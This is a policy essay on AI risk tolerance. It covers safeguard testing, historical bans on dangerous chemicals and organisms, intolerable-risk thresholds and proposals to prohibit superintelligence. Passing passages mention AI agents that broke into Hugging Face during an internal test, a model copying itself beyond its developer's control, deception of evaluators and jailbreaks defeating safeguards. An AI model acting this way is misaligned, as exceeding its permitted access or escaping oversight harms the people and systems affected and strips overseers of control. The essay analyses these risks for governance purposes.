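The people who would die if the risk estimate were wrong have the strongest claim to decide how much risk to accept, but it is hard to find out what they want. American voters do care about AI. In a November 2026 exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

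Neither result shows how much risk a regulator should allow. The poll question covered AI and data centres together, so someone angry about an electricity bill and someone afraid of an epidemic could give the same answer. People who voted against a data centre may just not have wanted one nearby. An elected government can fairly claim a mandate to do something about AI, but not to set a specific risk limit such as 1 in 100,000.

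A survey could ask for the number directly, but the wording of the question would strongly influence the answer. A 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people amounts to one death a year on average. Many people who would accept "one extra death a year" might refuse "a technology that could kill 100,000 people", although both phrases describe the same risk. Answering differently could be reasonable, since there are good reasons to fear one large disaster more than many small accidents.

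The question would also have to include the benefits and the alternatives. Few people would accept any risk of an epidemic without getting something in return, but many would accept a small risk in exchange for better medicines. Fewer would accept it if they knew that restricting the model to vetted laboratories would provide most of the same medicines with a tenth of the risk.

A citizens' panel can deal with some of this. Perhaps a hundred people, chosen at random, hear from and question developers, critics and doctors over several days, then recommend a limit. Panel members can examine the alternatives properly, unlike people answering a telephone survey. But the sample is small: with 100 people, chance alone can shift a result by about 10 percentage points either way, compared with 3 points in a survey of 1,000. Another weakness is that the organisers choose which experts the panel hears.

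Even a perfect survey wouldn't settle whose answer should set the limit. Starr's skiers can stay at home if they think a slope is too dangerous, but nobody can opt out of an epidemic. If a government sets the limit at the median answer, half the population has to bear more risk than it said it would accept. Setting it at the most cautious person's answer would probably rule out every model. In a democracy, people elect representatives to settle such disagreements, so panels and surveys are better used to advise a legislature than to replace it. British ministers decided how much risk to accept at Canvey Island in much this way.

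### Other people's countries

That solution doesn't work across borders. An American legislature answers to Americans, but a pathogen made with an American model could kill people anywhere. The EU protects its citizens partly by regulating what companies sell there, wherever they are based, and the code's drafters expected the rules to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But a developer can avoid those rules by not selling a model in Europe, and a pathogen made with that model could still infect Europeans.

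When several countries set separate limits, the least strict one largely determines the risk for everybody. Suppose two countries each limit their developers to a combined 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, and a third allows 1 in 1,000. The total chance of a disaster is then about 1 in 980 a year. If the first two countries banned AI, that chance would fall only to 1 in 1,000. A strict country can therefore protect its own people more by persuading the third to lower its limit than by lowering its own.

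Persuasion is difficult when each government also hopes to gain from having the most capable models. Trump gave the American lead over China as his reason for dropping the May order. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, Cantwell proposes common safety standards with allies. For China, she proposes a direct line, like the Cold War "red phone", for when an AI incident threatens either country. The line is a modest proposal, but it might help the two governments limit the damage from a risk that only one of them chose to take, and it doesn't require them to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

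## When is the inherent risk too high for any safeguard?

The inherent risk is too high when a single failure would do irreversible harm and nobody can show that the safeguards are reliable enough. A regulator or developer then has good reason to reject the system, whatever its safeguards. People have rejected some chemicals, food additives and organisms in this way. They disagree about whether to reject any AI system, mostly because they disagree about how likely a disaster is and whether anyone could make every developer stop.

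Most harms from AI can be stopped or reversed. For example, a developer can patch a jailbreak, and a company can restore a deleted database. But nobody can recall published weights or a virus that has begun to spread, and a model that copied itself onto computers outside its developer's control might be just as hard to recover.

### How much testing it would take

The share of risk that may get past the safeguards is the tolerated risk divided by the inherent risk, according to the formula for required effectiveness. The number of failed attacks testers need to confirm that share is about three divided by the share, according to the rule of three. Suppose society tolerates a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, and each attack is one skilled person working for 500 hours, or about three months full-time.

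| Inherent risk per year | Share that may get through | Trials needed without a failure | One person's working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 300 | 75 years |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 750 years |
| 1 in 10 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 7,500 years |

A rich company could hire 75 people for a year, but it could not find 7,500 with the right skills, and the model and the attacks on it would have changed by the time they finished. The best published test of Anthropic's classifiers took 1,736 hours, which would count as three or four of these trials.

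Turning the calculation around gives the highest inherent risk that n trials without a failure can support:

highest inherent risk = tolerated risk × n / 3

If the possible harm is so bad that society tolerates only 1 in 1,000,000, the same safeguards need ten times as much testing.

Evidence of safety can come from understanding how a system works, as well as from testing it. The engineers who couldn't crash a million bombs relied on physics to argue that certain parts would stop working in a fire. Nobody understands an AI model well enough to make a similar argument. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that training sets billions of numbers automatically, and that no one can say with certainty how the resulting model will act in new situations. Until someone can, the amount of testing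 limits how dangerous a model a developer can justify releasing.

### Chemicals a plant can do without

In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The plant made an ingredient of nylon from cyclohexane, a liquid about as flammable as petrol. Only about 6% of it reacted on each pass, so the plant kept a large quantity hot and under pressure. Tens of tonnes escaped when a temporary pipe broke. In a 1977 lecture, Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, drew the lesson that a plant can't leak what it doesn't contain. He wanted designers to ask whether they needed a dangerous material, or so much of it, before they added alarms and valves.

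In 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, which killed thousands of people. That night, the refrigeration unit for keeping the chemical cool was off, the flare for burning escaping gas was disconnected, and the scrubber couldn't neutralise all the gas. Kletz noted that the company had stored the chemical only for convenience. After the leak, other manufacturers cut their stocks or used the chemical as fast as they made it.

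Kletz's principle works when there is another way to make the product. It can also save money, because a plant with less dangerous material needs less protective equipment. But a refinery can't apply it to petrol, which is useful because it burns. AI developers have the same difficulty with hacking, since much of the dangerous knowledge is ordinary programming. But a model that answers questions about phone bills doesn't need virology, so its developer could filter that out with little effect on customers.

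### Additives banned at any dose

The Delaney clause, a 1958 US law, bans food additives at any dose if they cause cancer in people or animals. Congress chose a complete ban because scientists at the time couldn't say how much of a carcinogen was safe.

The clause also covered some pesticide residues in processed food, where it worked badly. Regulators had approved many older pesticides before requiring modern cancer tests, and farmers kept using them. A newer pesticide with a tiny cancer risk could fail under the clause even if it would have replaced a more dangerous one. The National Academy of Sciences called this the "Delaney paradox" in 1987. Chemists had also learned to detect much smaller traces than they could in 1958, so the clause now applied to residues that would once have gone undetected. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to exempt trivial risks, but a federal court ruled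 in 1992 that the law didn't allow it. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm instead.

The clause still applies to additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 because it had caused cancer in rats, although the agency did not think the evidence showed a danger to people. Losing the dye will matter little to most people, since sweets can be made in other colours. Saccharin, by contrast, was the only artificial sweetener on the American market when the agency tried to ban it in 1977, and Congress blocked the ban.

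An absolute ban therefore lasts longer when people can easily do without the product. Lawmakers also have to consider what people will use instead. A law that barred a new, well-protected AI model but left an older, poorly protected one on sale would repeat the mistake made with pesticides.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right hand. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. The scientists feared that it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

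Nobody could yet make such an organism, and the group thought it was at least a decade away. Some of its members had been working towards it. The group considered built-in safeguards, such as making the bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but concluded that people still shouldn't create the bacteria, because the safeguards might fail or somebody might remove them. They allowed that new evidence might show the danger to be much smaller.

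This refusal meant giving up unusually little, because no company was selling mirror bacteria and chemists can make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines, without a living cell. The few laboratories able to attempt the work also depend on funders who can refuse to pay for it. The refusal will be harder to maintain if the techniques become cheap enough for a small group to use without a grant.

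### Thresholds that ignore safeguards

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have proposed similar refusals for AI. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) suggest thresholds in eight areas, including weapons, cyberattacks, deception of evaluators and discrimination. For weapons of mass destruction, a model exceeds the threshold if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific papers and technical manuals. The researchers describe intolerable risks as "absolute" and see no benefit that could justify them.

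Raman and colleagues say that some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because attackers could get around virtually all of them with jailbreaks or further training. That was a fair description in early 2025 and still is for open-weight models, but the best-protected closed models have since become much harder to break. For models whose weights a developer plans to publish, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert. AI models already outperform experts on several written biology tests, so a threshold based on those tests would probably rule out publishing the strongest models now.

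The proposal avoids one of the Delaney clause's problems. Raman and colleagues say that a threshold shouldn't cover "anything detectable by any means available", since that would punish developers for testing carefully. They give a 10% improvement on a single measure, such as accuracy, as an example of a detectable but insignificant increase. They would also set a lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons than for hacking, because a software patch is quicker and cheaper than a new physical defence.

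The thresholds for "intolerable" risk are less absolute than they first appear. Crossing some of them would lead only to stricter risk management. The threshold for job losses also depends on whether society has adequate protections, such as a basic income, so it takes safeguards into account. This flexibility is sensible, but it means that a company could cross a threshold and still release its model.

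The same researchers are firmer in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025). They argue that safeguards are often too weak to be the only defence, so a company's plan for a model that approaches a threshold must include refusing to release it. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can do this, though no threshold required OpenAI to.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

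Others want to ban a whole class of AI systems before anyone builds them. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supported building it. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

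The signatories don't all read the statement the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. In practice it would be a ban with no end date, and the statement doesn't say who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

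The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed 95% don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported unregulated development, including people who might accept superintelligence under strict rules, so the 64% is better evidence of support for the statement.

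By September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain had proposed bans on superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on models trained with more than 10^25 operations until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both versions of the bill were still in committee.

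Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. That is a serious problem for a criminal law. Scientists can tell whether a bacterium is a mirror bacterium, but AI models surpass people in one field after another, and a court would have to decide when they had done so in "most" fields.

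Even OpenAI now accepts part of the argument. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, and these limits could rise as safeguards improve. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and they warn that even a system that behaves as its developers intend could be hard to control if people couldn't understand it.

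OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also leaves open who would enforce the limits. As it stands, the proposal commits the company to a principle but doesn't rule out any particular model.

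### The developer who doesn't stop

A refusal protects people only if nearly everyone joins it. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting dangerous AI development, estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

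They therefore propose an agreement led by both countries. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used, and require approval for those above 10^22. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could still use existing models. Governments would also restrict some research, because better training methods could otherwise produce more capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this doesn't exist.

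Their main argument is that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that other industries take strict precautions against far smaller risks. They also cite an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Yet Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

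The disagreement depends heavily on whether a halt would hold. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% if careful developers continue, 12% if they stop and others continue, and zero if the halt holds. Ignoring lost benefits, careful developers should stop if the halt has more than a 1 in 6 chance of holding, because (1 − 1/6) × 12% is 10%. If careful developers reduce the risk by more than this, the halt needs a better chance of holding.

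*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests that governments first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and chip monitoring needed to halt development, and decide later whether to use it. Both sides could support this. It would make a halt more likely to hold, although governments that had invested in an off switch might also face more pressure to use it.

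### What refusal gives up

Refusing a system also means giving up its benefits. Amodei expects large gains in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty, and OpenAI adds defence against cyberattacks. Scher and colleagues list lost benefits among the drawbacks of their plan. These losses are much larger than those from giving up a food dye, so a refusal needs stronger evidence of danger.

That evidence is hard to get before anyone has built the system. Biologists could reason about mirror bacteria from what they know of immune systems, but AI developers can't work out a model's abilities from its design in the same way. A regulator therefore has to rely on a crude proxy, such as computing power, or wait for tests of the finished model. Waiting is reasonable if the danger begins at release, but less so if it begins earlier, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal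 test.

Amodei also rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their models. This is true of residual risk, and it is a good reply to anyone who treats every developer as equally dangerous. But his argument doesn't show that careful choices can reduce the risk enough, or that anyone could confirm it if they did.

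A related argument is that safeguards improve through use. Anthropic's classifiers got better after outsiders broke the early versions, and nobody would have found some of those weaknesses through analysis alone. Learning from failures works as long as people survive them and can correct them. The argument therefore supports releasing models in stages to users whose access the developer can withdraw, but gives little support to publishing the weights of a model that could help start an epidemic.

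Partly effective safeguards can even make society worse off, by making a system safe enough for the developer to gain from releasing it but not safe enough for everyone else. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the "dangerous valley". Suppose a release would earn the developer $5 billion and be worth $20 billion to society as a whole. A catastrophe would cost society $1 trillion, but the developer could lose at most $50 billion.

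With a 20% chance of catastrophe, the developer expects to lose $10 billion and doesn't release the model. Safeguards reduce the chance to 5%, which lowers the developer's expected loss to $2.5 billion. The developer then releases the model, and society takes on an expected loss of $50 billion for a gain of $20 billion. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing as one remedy, so that a regulator can block a release that is worthwhile only for the developer.

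### A release that saves 5,000 lives a year

Suppose a model would help scientists develop medicines that save 5,000 lives a year. Even with the best available safeguards, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone start an epidemic that kills 10 million people. That is an average of 1,000 deaths a year, so releasing the model would save a net 4,000 lives a year on average. But if the law forbids any release with more than a 1 in 1,000,000 yearly chance of killing that many people, the model's risk is 100 times the legal limit.

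| True yearly chance of the epidemic | Average deaths per year | Decision by expected value | Decision by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 | Release | Release |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | Release | Refuse |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | Refuse | Refuse |

The decision depends mostly on whether the estimate of 1 in 10,000 is reliable. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that the analysts missed a route to disaster and the true risk is 1 in 100. Expected deaths then rise to 5,950 a year (0.95 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 100,000), and refusing also has the better expected value. A fixed limit protects people when analysts are overconfident in this way, which is easy to imagine because estimates of the same AI risk can differ more than tenfold.

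If the estimate were reliable, the limit would be harder to defend. Its supporters would have to count each death in the epidemic as more than five times as bad as a death from disease. That is a large multiple, even though an epidemic does extra harm by overwhelming hospitals and disrupting food supplies.

A strict limit can also rule out a good compromise. If the developer gave the model only to vetted laboratories, it might keep 90% of the benefit with a tenth of the risk. That would save 4,500 lives a year and cause an average of 100 deaths, which is better than a full release. If we include the same 1 in 20 chance that the risk is a hundred times higher than estimated, the average rises to only about 600 deaths. The limit would still forbid this restricted release, because a 1 in 100,000 chance of the epidemic is ten times what it allows.
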